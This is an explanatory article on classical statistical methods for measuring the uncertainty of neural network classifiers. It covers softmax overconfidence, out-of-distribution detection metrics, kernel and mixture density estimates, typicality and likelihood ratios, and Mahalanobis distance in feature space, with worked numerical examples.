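# Classical statistical measures of uncertainty for neural network classifiers

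## What a classifier's probabilities leave out

A neural network classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph or a medical scan, to one class on a fixed list, and it outputs a probability for every class. These probabilities only compare the listed classes with one another, and they can be high for an input that resembles nothing in the training data. Someone who acts on the classifier's answer at 0.99 and calls a doctor at 0.55 may therefore trust a prediction they should have checked. To address this, researchers have turned to older statistical tools (density estimates, distances, Bayesian error bars) to compute an *uncertainty score*, a number for each input that is higher when the prediction deserves less trust.

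### From features to probabilities

Most classifiers split into two steps, a division that Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, also use. A feature map, which takes up nearly all of the network, turns the input x into a vector h(x) of activations in the last hidden layer. These activations are the *features*. A linear layer then computes z = W h(x) + b, which gives one number per class, the *logits*, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities:

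pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …), with one term in the sum for each class.

Suppose a network classifies pictures as cat, dog or horse, and one picture produces the features (2, 1). The weights are (1, 1) for cat, (0, 1) for dog and (1, −2) for horse, and b is zero. The logits are then 3, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 20.1, 2.7 and 1.0, which add up to 23.8, so the softmax probabilities are 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042.

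Dividing by the sum forces the three probabilities to add up to one whatever the picture shows, which leaves nothing for "none of these". Given a photograph of an airplane, the classifier has to split the probability among cat, dog and horse. If the photograph produces the features (2, 1), the classifier gives cat a probability of 0.844. The softmax also discards the overall level of the logits. Only the differences between them matter, so −7, −9 and −10 give exactly the same probabilities as 3, 1 and 0. Harang and Rudd (2018), in *Towards Principled Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Networks*, call the resulting problem open-set uncertainty. A classifier that does not limit its decisions to the region the training data cover will assign inputs from a new class to a known one, usually with very high confidence.

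### Confidence far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that, for a large family of networks, confidence grows as inputs move further from the training data. A ReLU is a hidden unit that outputs max(0, t), where t is its weighted input, so its output is flat at zero when t is negative and rises in a straight line when t is positive.

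One dimension is enough to see the mechanism. Take a single input x and two classes, with training examples of class B between −2 and 0 and of class A between 0 and 2. Let three hidden units produce this difference between the logits:

z(A) − z(B) = max(0, x) − 0.2 · max(0, x − 1) − max(0, −x)

The first and last units both bend at 0, but their bends cancel, so the function bends only at 1. To the right of 1 it is the line 0.8x + 0.2. At x = 2, the edge of the data, the difference is 1.8 and the probability of A is 0.86. The line keeps rising where there is no training data, so at x = 10, eight units beyond the nearest training example, the difference is 8.2 and the probability is 0.9997.

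The proof for many dimensions uses the same argument. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many convex regions, and inside each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. A straight path outward from the origin cannot re-enter a convex region after leaving it, and since there are finitely many regions, the path eventually stays in one. From then on, every logit changes linearly with distance. The logit with the largest slope exceeds the others by a growing margin, so the probability of its class tends to 1.

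The theorem needs one condition, that no two classes have identical linear weights within a region. Removing the unit max(0, −x) from the example violates this condition, because the two logits are then equal whenever x is below zero, and the probability stays at 0.5. Hein and colleagues think identical weights hardly ever occur in a normally trained network, and they know of no way to enforce them during training. Dividing all the logits by a constant, the "temperature", before the softmax doesn't help either. With a temperature of 10, the example reaches 0.9997 at x = 100 instead of x = 10.

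A radial basis function network becomes less confident far from the training data. Each of its logits is a sum of bumps centred on the training points, and far from all of these points the bumps shrink towards zero, so the probabilities become nearly equal. A Bayesian treatment of the weights can also limit the confidence of a ReLU network.

The theorem does not strictly apply to images, because pixel values lie between 0 and 1 and so cannot be scaled without limit. Hein and colleagues tested the idea on images by multiplying random noise images by a growing factor until the network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle). When they projected the scaled noise back into the valid pixel range, at least 98.7% of the images still received a confidence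 above 95% on each of the four datasets they tried.

Overconfidence is less severe on natural images. The CIFAR-10 network's highest class probability averaged 0.949 on its own test images and 0.800 on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of its classes. The softmax therefore carries some information about unfamiliarity, but much less than one would want. Hein and colleagues also trained networks to assign equal probabilities to all classes on noise, using the point of highest confidence they could find near each noise image. This lowered the average on house numbers to 0.263, but the average on CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much like those of CIFAR-10, was still 0.764.

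### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

A classifier can split its probability evenly between classes for two different reasons. The first is *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from real ambiguity in the input. Some photographs, for example, are so small and blurred that people disagree about them. *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026), which presents a software package for uncertainty methods, reports that the dataset CIFAR-10H contains around 51 human labels for each CIFAR-10 test image. If 30 of 51 people call an image a cat and 21 call it a dog, probabilities of 0.59 and 0.41 describe it fairly, and more training photographs would not change that.

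*Epistemic* uncertainty comes from limited data or limited knowledge of the right model. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that separates apes from bears and meets an ape of a breed missing from its training set. People can easily tell that the picture shows an ape, so the uncertainty lies in the network, and training it on photographs of that breed would remove it.

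A single list of probabilities cannot tell the two apart. Imagine two networks that fit the training data equally well. On the blurred photograph both give (0.5, 0.5). On the unfamiliar ape one gives (1, 0) and the other (0, 1). The average is (0.5, 0.5) in both cases. The usual way to separate them relies on entropy, −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ, which is 1 bit for an even split between two classes and 0 for certainty:

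entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the predictions + disagreement between them

The average entropy represents aleatoric uncertainty, and the disagreement (formally, a mutual information) represents epistemic uncertainty. The total is 1 in both examples, but it is all aleatoric for the blurred photograph (1 = 1 + 0) and all epistemic for the ape (1 = 0 + 1).

The separation works badly on real networks. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) computed both terms for twelve methods on ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in a thousand classes. The rank correlation between the two was at least 0.78 for every method. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are also rare in ImageNet, but the paper estimated, using a related decomposition, that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45.

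The definitions of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also have weaknesses. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that a coin toss looks like pure chance until somebody measures the physical state of the coin, and the same uncertainty then counts as missing knowledge. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds together, likewise notes that measuring additional features of the input can reduce aleatoric uncertainty. Whether more data could remove an uncertainty may also be a separate question from where it came from, an observation that *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) credits to Baan and colleagues and presents with several similar criticisms. The two terms are still useful, provided one fixes the inputs and the kind of model before using them.

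### Three jobs for a score

People want uncertainty scores for at least three purposes. The first is *out-of-distribution* (OOD) detection, which means finding inputs that come from a different distribution than the training data. The second is flagging predictions that are likely to be wrong. The third is providing *calibrated* probabilities, so that about 80% of the predictions made with probability 0.8 are correct.

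Detecting unfamiliar inputs, detecting errors and calibrating probabilities are different problems. If the ape and bear classifier correctly labels an ape of a new breed, the input is unfamiliar but there is no error to detect. If it labels an ordinary bear "ape", a perfect OOD detector would not flag the error because the bear is familiar. Good calibration doesn't guarantee that errors can be detected either. A classifier that is right 80% of the time and outputs 0.8 for every input is perfectly calibrated, but its score is useless for picking out the mistakes. A classifier that outputs 0.99 whenever it is right and 0.95 whenever it is wrong would have errors that are trivial to find, even though its probabilities would be badly misleading.

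The standard measure of OOD detection is the AUROC, the chance that a random OOD input gets a higher uncertainty score than a random in-distribution one. Guessing gives 0.5. A stricter measure is the FPR at 95% TPR, which is the share of OOD inputs that pass a threshold set to let through 95% of in-distribution inputs.

If 20 in-distribution inputs have whole-number scores from 1 to 20, and four OOD inputs score 12.5, 17.5, 18.5 and 30, then the OOD inputs score higher than 12, 17, 18 and 20 of the in-distribution inputs, respectively. The OOD input therefore has the higher score in 67 of the 80 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.84. Accepting 95% of the in-distribution inputs means accepting every score up to 19. This also accepts three of the four OOD inputs, so the FPR at 95% TPR is 75%.

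A filter can therefore have a respectable-sounding AUROC and still stop very little. This also happens with real networks. When Hein and colleagues used softmax confidence to separate CIFAR-10 images from house numbers, the AUROC was 0.850, but the FPR at 95% TPR was 78.3%.

The AUROC can also measure how well a score detects errors, with wrong predictions in place of OOD inputs and correct ones in place of in-distribution inputs. But a method that alters the classifier also alters the set of errors to be found, and Jaeger and colleagues point out that a worse classifier can get a higher AUROC by making extra mistakes that are easy to spot. Accuracy after rejection avoids this problem. One discards, say, the most uncertain 10% of inputs and measures accuracy on the rest. Repeating this for every rejection rate gives a curve, and the area under it evaluates the classifier and the score together.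 Jaeger and colleagues prefer to average the error rate over thresholds, where lower is better.

The usual measure of calibration is the *expected calibration error*. To compute it, one sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. If 60 predictions have an average confidence of 0.95 and 90% of them are right, while the other 40 have an average confidence of 0.70 and 60% are right, the error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07. Methods for reducing this error use held-out data to adjust the classifier's probabilities.

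A score can do one job well and another badly, as Mucsányi and colleagues found when they compared 18 methods on ImageNet. The Mahalanobis method, which measures how far an input's features lie from the average features of each class, was the best at detecting corrupted images, but it was the only method whose area under the accuracy curve did not exceed 0.91. Its detection result deserves some suspicion, because it was the only method tuned on corruptions of exactly the severity used in the test, and its lead vanished when the severity rose by one step. Temperature scaling and the Laplace approximation (a Gaussian stand-in for the range of plausible weights) ranked errors no better than the unmodified network, but their calibration error was far smaller.

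Hofman and colleagues report a similar split for DDU, a method that estimates density in feature space. On ImageNet, DDU and the plain network had almost the same accuracy after rejection (areas under the accuracy-rejection curve of 0.928 and 0.927). DDU was worse at detecting OOD photographs of classes that closely resemble ImageNet's own, with an AUROC of 0.681 against 0.777 for the plain network.

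The plain softmax is hard to beat at finding errors. Jaeger and colleagues tested it against scores from several research traditions on ordinary test data, corrupted images, unseen varieties of known classes and entirely new classes. No other score beat it across that whole range, and the scores designed for OOD detection led mainly when the new classes were very different from the old ones. Published softmax results may even be too low because of rounding. In 32-bit arithmetic, many high probabilities round to exactly 1, so they can no longer be ranked. For one CIFAR-10 network, switching to 64 bits raised the AUROC for detecting errors from 0.86 to 0.95.

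### What classical statistics can add

Softmax confidence thus reflects doubt about which known class is right reasonably well, but it poorly reflects whether the input belongs with the training data. Classical statistics offers three quantities that bear on this second question. The first is how common the input is, which a density estimate gives. The second is how far the input lies from the training data, relative to the data's own spread. The third is how well the data determine the model. Bayesian inference addresses this by keeping every setting of the weights that fits reasonably well, instead of only the best one. Harang and Rudd proposed a similar division, with density estimation for shifts in the data between training and use, and Bayesian methods for the uncertainty already present in the training set.

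The one-dimensional network illustrates all three. At x = 10 its softmax gave class A a probability of 0.9997. A density estimate fitted to examples between −2 and 2 would be close to zero there, and the nearest example is eight units away. As for the model, suppose the few examples near the right-hand edge allow the logit difference to have any slope from −0.2 to 1.8 beyond x = 1. At x = 2 the logit difference then ranges from 0.8 to 2.8, and every plausible network predicts A. At x = 10 it ranges from −0.8 to 17.2, and some of those networks predict B.

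## Estimating how common an input is

Bishop (1994), in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, studied how a network's reliability depends on how much an input differs from the training data. His example was monitoring pipelines that carry a mixture of oil, water and gas. *Multiphase Flow Monitoring in Oil Pipelines* (1995) explains that such a system can be difficult or impossible to model from first principles, but that a network can learn the task from enough labelled measurements. The network can become unreliable, however, when the pipeline produces a flow unlike any in the training set. Bishop thought a key obstacle to using networks in industry was the difficulty of showing that they would stay reliable in routine use. He described a numerical procedure for assessing novelty and demonstrated it on the pipeline problem.

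The procedure relies on an estimate of the input *density*, the probability per unit volume at a point in input space. A low density means that similar inputs were rare in training.

### Why sparse regions are a problem

Bishop (1995), in *Neural Networks for Pattern Recognition*, derives the connection between density and reliability for a network that predicts a number by minimising squared error. With unlimited training data, the average error is

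E = ½ ∫ (y(x) − t(x))² p(x) dx + a constant,

where y(x) is the network's output, t(x) is the true average of the target at x, and p(x) is the input density. The constant comes from noise in the targets, which no network can remove. Because p(x) multiplies the squared error, a mistake costs a lot where inputs are common and almost nothing where they are rare.

Suppose 99.9% of the inputs fall in region R and 0.1% in region S. An error of 0.1 throughout R adds 0.999 × 0.01, or about 0.01, to the average squared error. An error of 1 throughout S adds only 0.001. If training minimizes this average, removing the small error therefore lowers the training loss about ten times as much as removing the large one.

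Training also does little to constrain a classifier's probabilities on rare inputs. The usual training loss is the average of −log pₖ, where pₖ is the probability the network gives to the correct class k. With unlimited data, this loss equals a constant plus the average, weighted by p(x), of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the gap between the network's probabilities and the true ones. Where p(x) is close to zero, the network can therefore output almost any probabilities with little effect on the loss.

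A low density therefore means that the data did little to determine the output. The output may still be right, for example if the pattern the network learned also holds in the sparse region.

Bayes' theorem shows why the class probabilities contain so little of this information. In the form given by Bishop (1995), in *Neural Networks*, a conference paper on dependable systems, it reads

P(class k | x) = p(x | class k) P(class k) / p(x).

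The density p(x) is only a divisor, like the sum in the softmax. Suppose two equally common classes have inputs that follow Gaussians with variance 1, centred at −1 and 1. At x = 10, the density is about 2 × 10⁻²⁷ for the first class and 10⁻¹⁸ for the second. Neither class would ever produce such an input in practice, but the second class gets a probability of 0.999999998 because its density is nearly 500 million times larger. This probability is correct if the input must belong to one of the listed classes, which the softmax also assumes.

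The same paper recommends refusing to classify an input when its largest class probability falls below a threshold. This rule rejects inputs in regions where the classes overlap, but it would accept x = 10 at almost any threshold.

### Kernel and mixture estimates

The simplest way to estimate density is to count the training points in a small region. If K of the N training points fall in a region of volume V, the density there is roughly K/(NV). The region must be large enough to contain a reasonable number of points but small enough for the density to be nearly constant inside it.

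A *kernel* or *Parzen* estimate replaces the hard edges of the region with a smooth bump around each training point. With Gaussian bumps in d dimensions, it is

p(x) = (1/N) Σₙ (2πh²)^(−d/2) exp(−‖x − xₙ‖² / 2h²),

where the sum runs over the training points xₙ. The *bandwidth* h sets the width of the bumps.

For example, if five training inputs lie at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 and h = 1, the bumps have heights 0.054, 0.242, 0.399, 0.242 and 0.054 at x = 0. The estimated density there is their average, 0.198. The table compares three bandwidths. Its last column uses a check described below.

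| Bandwidth h | Density at 0 | Density at 0.5 | Density at 10 | Typical density at a left-out point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.399 | 0.035 | practically 0 | 0.000003 |
| 1 | 0.198 | 0.196 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.077 | 0.076 | 0.012 | 0.07 |

With a bandwidth of 0.2, the estimate has a separate spike at each training point, and an ordinary input at 0.5 looks ten times rarer than one at 0. A bandwidth of 5 blurs the data so much that an input at 10 looks only about six times rarer than one at 0. Averaged over possible training sets, the estimate equals the true density blurred by the kernel, so a large bandwidth causes systematic error. A small bandwidth instead makes the estimate noisy.

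Choosing the bandwidth that makes the training data most probable doesn't work, because that bandwidth is always zero, which puts an infinitely tall spike at each point. In the example, h = 0.2 already gives the training points an average density of 0.40, compared with 0.17 for h = 1. One remedy is to leave out each point in turn and estimate its density from the other four. The last column of the table gives the geometric mean of the five results, and h = 1 is clearly the best of the three bandwidths.

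A kernel estimate has to store every training point and visit all of them for each new input. A *Gaussian mixture* is more compact. Jordan and Bishop (1996), in *Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, write it as a weighted sum of a few Gaussians,

p(x) = π₁ N(x; μ₁, Σ₁) + … + π_M N(x; μ_M, Σ_M),

where the weights π add up to one and each Gaussian has its own centre μ and its own matrix Σ, which sets its width in each direction. The kernel estimate is the special case with one Gaussian per training point, equal weights and a single shared width. At the other extreme, one Gaussian fitted to the five points has mean 0 and variance 2. It gives a density of 0.0005 at x = 5, close to the 0.0009 from the kernel estimate with h = 1. It would do badly if the data formed two separate clusters, because it would put its highest density in the gap between them.

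Jordan and Bishop mention that Tarassenko applied these estimates to mammograms. He fitted a probability density to regions of normal mammograms, and his system marked regions where this density was low for an experienced clinician to examine. This design needs no examples of tumours, which helps when abnormal cases are rare and varied.

### From a density to a probability of novelty

A density is not a probability, and a value of 0.0009 does not by itself tell anyone whether to raise an alarm. Bayes' theorem can convert it into a probability if one also specifies how novel inputs are distributed. Let r be the share of inputs that are novel, and suppose that novel inputs have the same density c everywhere in some large region. Then

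P(novel | x) = r c / (r c + (1 − r) p(x)).

The probability exceeds one half when p(x) is below r c / (1 − r). The rule is therefore a threshold on the density, and the assumptions about novel inputs determine its value.

In the five-point example with h = 1, suppose a tenth of all inputs are novel. Then c is 1/20 if the novel inputs are spread evenly from −10 to 10, and 1/200 if they are spread evenly from −100 to 100.

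| Input x | Density p(x) | P(novel), range −10 to 10 | P(novel), range −100 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.198 | 0.03 | 0.003 |
| 3 | 0.060 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.012 | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.0009 | 0.86 | 0.38 |

With the same training data, the input at 5 counts as novel under one assumption and familiar under the other. The effect grows quickly with the number of input dimensions. If a system has twelve sensors, doubling the assumed range of each one divides c by 2¹², or 4,096.

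The value of c does not affect how the rule ranks inputs, and so does not affect the AUROC, but the ranking does depend on the assumption that the density of novel inputs is constant. Suppose instead that a known fault produces readings around 3, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and again accounts for a tenth of the inputs. The probability that a reading comes from the fault is then 0.60 for a reading of 3 and 0.03 for a reading of 5, even though 3 is closer to the training data.

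The training data contain no novel inputs, so one cannot estimate the constant from them. The constant is an assumption, reasonable only when there is no better information. One can partly check the result by holding back a known class or operating condition during training and seeing whether the rule flags it, but this provides little evidence about other kinds of novelty.

Others worked on the same problem at the time. Padhraic Smyth, in *Markov Monitoring with Unknown States* (1994), extended a fault monitor for a large radio antenna to recognise faults its designers had not listed. Roberts and Tarassenko (1994), in *A Probabilistic Resource Allocating Network for Novelty Detection*, wanted fewer hand-picked thresholds. Their method adds Gaussians to a mixture as it works through examples of normal behaviour, and the threshold it uses during this training later serves as the novelty boundary.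 This removes the need to choose a separate novelty threshold, but somebody still has to set the training threshold. Roberts and Tarassenko applied the method to detecting epileptic seizures in a medical recording.

### Raw images have too many dimensions

These methods suit problems with a handful of sensor readings. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so it is a point in 3,072 dimensions. A histogram that only records whether each value is in the upper or lower half of its range would have 2³⁰⁷² bins, or about 10⁹²⁵. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so almost every new photograph would land in an empty bin.

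Smooth kernels help in low dimensions, but the number of points they need still grows rapidly with dimension. Silverman (1986), in *Density Estimation for Statistics and Data Analysis*, calculated how many points a kernel estimate with the best possible bandwidth needs to find the density at the centre of a standard Gaussian with a relative mean squared error below 0.1. It needs 4 points in one dimension, 19 in two, 768 in five and 842,000 in ten.

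More data helps less as the dimension grows. For a smooth density, the mean squared error of a Gaussian kernel estimate shrinks in proportion to N^(−4/(4+d)), where N is the number of data points and d is the dimension. Halving the error takes 2.4 times as many points in one dimension and 2⁷⁶⁹ times as many, or more than 10²³¹, in 3,072 dimensions.

Estimating the density of real images is easier than this calculation suggests, because they do not fill the space. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, and Jordan and Bishop point out that strong correlations like these effectively confine most real data to far fewer dimensions. Deep generative models exploit this structure. One kind, the *normalizing flow*, learns an invertible function that turns images into vectors with a Gaussian distribution. The density of an image is the Gaussian density of its vector multiplied by the factor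 by which the function stretches volume at that image. Such models can assign densities to new photographs and generate fairly realistic ones, so they looked like a natural replacement for the kernel estimate.

### High density where no data fall

The replacement failed when Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) tested it in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* They trained a normalizing flow on CIFAR-10, and it assigned photographs of house numbers a higher density than CIFAR-10's own test images. Such results are usually given in bits per colour value (−log₂ of the density, divided by the number of colour values), so fewer bits mean a higher density. CIFAR-10 test images averaged about 3.5 bits and house numbers about 2.4. Over an image's 3,072 values, this difference corresponds to a density ratio of more than 2³⁰⁰⁰.

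Nalisnick and colleagues saw the same effect in other types of generative model and with other pairs of datasets, including clothing and handwritten digits. The effect was not symmetric, since a model trained on house numbers gave CIFAR-10 images a lower density, as one would hope.

A Gaussian in many dimensions behaves similarly. If it has 1,000 independent coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance 1, its density is highest where every coordinate is zero. But the squared distance of a sample from this point is a sum of 1,000 squares, each with mean 1 and variance 2, so it has mean 1,000 and standard deviation √2000, or about 45. Practically every sample has a squared distance between 800 and 1,200. The density at the centre is e⁵⁰⁰ times the density at a squared distance of 1,000, but there is so little volume near the centre that samples almost never land there. The thin shell where nearly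 all samples land is the Gaussian's *typical set*.

Suppose a foreign source produces points with the same mean but a variance of 0.5 in each coordinate. Their squared distances from the mean are around 500, with a standard deviation of about 22. In practice, all of these points have a higher density under the original Gaussian than any of its own samples. A detector that flags low densities would therefore have an AUROC of almost exactly 0, much worse than guessing, even though its density model is perfect.

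House numbers similarly have average pixel values close to those of CIFAR-10, but their values vary less. Nalisnick and colleagues used an approximation of the model's density to show that this lower variation alone would tend to raise the density of house numbers. They also found that reducing an image's contrast increased its density, and that images of a single colour had some of the highest densities.

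### The same data in different coordinates

A density depends on the units used to measure the input. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) argues that this undermines the use of density for detecting anomalies, even when the density is estimated without error.

Suppose an engineer records a sensor reading x that lies between 0 and 1 and has density 2x. The density is 1.8 at x = 0.9 and 0.2 at x = 0.1, so the lower reading looks anomalous. A second engineer records y = x² instead. When a change of variable stretches an interval, it spreads the same probability over a greater length, so the new density is the old density divided by the rate of stretching. For y this rate is 2x, so the density is 2x / 2x = 1 everywhere and neither reading looks unusual. A third engineer records z = x⁴, which stretches at the rate 4x³ and so has density 1/(2x²).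 This is 50 at x = 0.1 and 0.62 at x = 0.9, so the higher reading now looks anomalous.

The three engineers have the same information, since each can calculate the others' numbers, and they all know the true density. Their detectors still disagree because which inputs count as low-density depends on the units.

In several dimensions, the rate of stretching becomes the absolute value of the determinant of the matrix of partial derivatives, and the rest of the argument is unchanged. Le Lan and Dinh conclude that using densities to find anomalies relies on strong hidden assumptions, which people should state. One is that the chosen coordinates are the right ones. This is far from obvious for images, because digital cameras usually store brightness on a nonlinear scale, so a density over stored pixel values differs from a density over amounts of light.

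The same difficulty affects the constant in the novelty rule. Novel inputs that are spread evenly over x are not spread evenly over x⁴, so whether their distribution counts as "constant" depends on the units. The rule still gives consistent answers as long as one converts both densities when changing units.

### Likelihood ratios and typicality tests

A likelihood ratio makes the comparison explicit by dividing the density of an input by its density under a second model. Changing the coordinates divides both densities at a given input by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. In the sensor example, if the second model is uniform in x, the ratios at 0.1 and 0.9 are 0.2 and 1.8. In the coordinate z, the second model's densities at these readings are 250 and 0.34, so the ratios are still 50/250 = 0.2 and 0.62/0.34 ≈ 1.8.

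*Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2019) trained the second model on images with some pixels replaced at random. This was meant to destroy the shape of the object but preserve general properties, such as the amount of empty background, which would then cancel in the ratio. With pictures of clothing as the training data and handwritten digits as the foreign data, plain density had an AUROC of 0.089 and the ratio had one of 0.994. *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models* (Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, 2020) replaced the second model with an ordinary image compressor. Plain images compress to small files, so the score uses the file size to correct for the high density that such images tend to receive.

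These results show that a good comparison can remove much of the problem. But the second model serves as the distribution of novel inputs in Bayes' theorem, so it is an assumption, like Bishop's constant. If the foreign images differ from the training images mainly in their background, a ratio designed to cancel the background will tend to miss them.

Typicality tests flag densities that are too high as well as too low. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues proposed one in a second 2019 paper, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*. It compares the average of −log p(x) over a group of inputs with the value expected for data from the model. For the 1,000-dimensional Gaussian, this amounts to checking whether the squared distance from the centre is close to 1,000. The foreign points are easy to detect because their squared distance is around 500, which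 is 11 standard deviations too low.

However, the test reduces an input to one number, and very strange inputs can have a typical value. For example, a point with one coordinate equal to 31.6 and the other 999 equal to zero has a squared distance of about 1,000, so it passes the test, although the Gaussian would essentially never produce a coordinate above 10. Averaging over a group of inputs makes small shifts easier to see, but it requires several inputs from the same source, which someone deciding about a single medical scan doesn't have. Typicality also depends on the coordinates. In the sensor example, every reading has the same density in y, so no reading can have an atypical density.

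Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, doubt that typical sets explain the failures on images. In the Gaussian example, the foreign points lie where the true density is high. The same would be true of house numbers only if the true distribution of CIFAR-10 images gave them a high density, and it is hard to see why a distribution of animal and vehicle images would. They think it more plausible that the models estimate the density wrongly, and they show that even a small error can ruin detection.

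This view is compatible with Le Lan and Dinh's argument. A density of exactly zero remains zero however one stretches the coordinates, so a perfect model would reliably detect inputs that the training distribution can never produce. The choice of coordinates matters for inputs that are possible but rare. Zhang and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee results better than chance without assumptions about which foreign distributions matter, because for any score there could be a foreign source that produces only inputs with low scores.

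More recent work has not settled the matter. In *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) return to the difference between density and volume, arguing that simple images can have high density but almost no probability if the model confines them to a region with very few dimensions. Their detector therefore combines the density with an estimate of the number of dimensions around the input. Li and colleagues (2025), who mainly criticise detectors based on classifiers, conclude that density estimates and generative models have fundamental limitations of their own.

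## Distance to class means in feature space

Unfamiliar inputs are easier to detect from a classifier's hidden features than from raw pixels. A ResNet, a common kind of image network, turns the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 photograph into 512 features, and training pulls images of the same class together in this space. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee et al., 2018) measures uncertainty as the distance from an input's features to the nearest class mean, scaled by the spread of the data. This requires no retraining or second network.

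### The calculation

The first step is to run the training images through the finished network and record the features h of each one. Averaging these within each class k gives the class mean μₖ. The second step is to measure how the features scatter around the means:

Σ = the average of (h − μ_y)(h − μ_y)ᵀ over all training images, where y is each image's own class.

The diagonal of this covariance matrix contains the variance of each feature around its class mean, and the other entries are the covariances between pairs of features. All classes share the same matrix.

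For a new input with features h, the squared *Mahalanobis distance* to class k is

dₖ² = (h − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μₖ),

and the uncertainty score is the smallest of these distances over all classes.

When the features are uncorrelated, the formula divides each difference by that feature's standard deviation, squares the results and adds them up. When they are correlated, it does the same along the eigenvectors of Σ, the directions along which the data are uncorrelated. If l₁, l₂, … are the offsets from the mean along these directions and λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances, then d² = l₁²/λ₁ + l₂²/λ₂ + …. The same offset therefore adds more to the distance in a direction where the training data vary little.

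Suppose a network has two features and two classes, with class means (0, 0) and (6, 0). The classes share a diagonal covariance matrix with variances 4 and 1/4. The points (3, 0) and (0, 3) are both at a Euclidean distance of 3 from the nearest mean. The squared Mahalanobis distance of (3, 0) is 3²/4 = 2.25 from either mean. For (0, 3), it is 3²/(1/4) = 36 from the first mean and 6²/4 + 36 = 45 from the second, so its score is the smaller value, 36.

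The squared distances of the training images from their own class means average exactly the number of features, because the same images determine Σ. With two features the average is 2, so a score of 2.25 is ordinary, while a score of 36 corresponds to a distance of six standard deviations.

The method stores only one mean vector per class and one covariance matrix, so unlike a kernel estimate, it does not slow down as the training set grows. Adding a class only requires computing its mean and updating the covariance.

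### Inverting the covariance and choosing a layer

One reason to share the covariance between classes is that a single class often has too few images to determine its own. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class. After one subtracts their mean, these span at most 499 dimensions, so the covariance of 512 features for that class has no inverse. The 50,000 images of all classes together usually suffice. (DDU, the density method mentioned earlier, does fit a separate Gaussian to each class.)

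Even the shared matrix may have no inverse, for example when a hidden unit outputs zero for every training image and so has zero variance. More often, some directions have a tiny variance, and dividing by it magnifies any error in the estimate. A common remedy, which *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) uses, is to add a small number ε to every diagonal entry before inverting. This stabilises the score but also changes it. In the two-point example, ε = 0.25 halves the squared distance of (0, 3) from 36 to 18 but only reduces that of (3, 0) from 2.25 to 2.12.

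Another option is a pseudo-inverse, which ignores directions with zero variance. It therefore gives no weight to a unit that was inactive throughout training but activates on a new image, even though that activation is strong evidence that the image is novel.

The distances are worth computing on held-out images too. If they are much larger than on the training images, the network or the covariance has fitted the training set too closely. For the same reason, the rejection threshold should be set on held-out data.

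The method works with any layer. Early convolutional layers produce a grid of values for each of many channels, and Lee and colleagues average each channel over its grid. For a layer with 64 channels on a 32 × 32 grid, this reduces the number of features from 65,536 to 64, so the covariance matrix has 4,096 entries instead of over four billion. Lee and colleagues found that earlier layers often detected particular kinds of foreign image better than the last one. Müller and Hein (2025) point out in *Mahalanobis++* that most later work uses only the last hidden layer, but *Don't Collapse Your Features* again favours combining several scales.

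### The link to the softmax

Lee and colleagues justify their score with a result from classical statistics. Suppose the features of each class k follow a Gaussian with mean μₖ and the shared covariance Σ, and let πₖ be the proportion of inputs that belong to class k. The logarithm of the density p(h | k) is then −½ dₖ² plus a constant that is the same for every class. Multiplying out the squared distance gives

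dₖ² = hᵀΣ⁻¹h − 2 μₖᵀΣ⁻¹h + μₖᵀΣ⁻¹μₖ.

The quadratic term hᵀΣ⁻¹h does not depend on the class. In Bayes' theorem it contributes the same factor to the density of every class, so it cancels when one divides by the sum. What remains is

P(class k | h) = exp(wₖᵀh + bₖ) / (the sum of the same expression over all classes),

with weights wₖ = Σ⁻¹μₖ and bias bₖ = −½ μₖᵀΣ⁻¹μₖ + log πₖ. This is exactly a linear layer followed by a softmax. Statisticians call the model *linear discriminant analysis*.

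If the two classes in the example are equally common, the second class's logit minus the first's is 1.5h₁ − 4.5, where h₁ is the first feature. This difference is 0 at (3, 0) and −4.5 at (0, 3).

| Features | Distance to nearest mean | Squared Mahalanobis distance | Probability of first class |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3 | 2.25 | 0.50 |
| (0, 3) | 3 | 36 | 0.99 |

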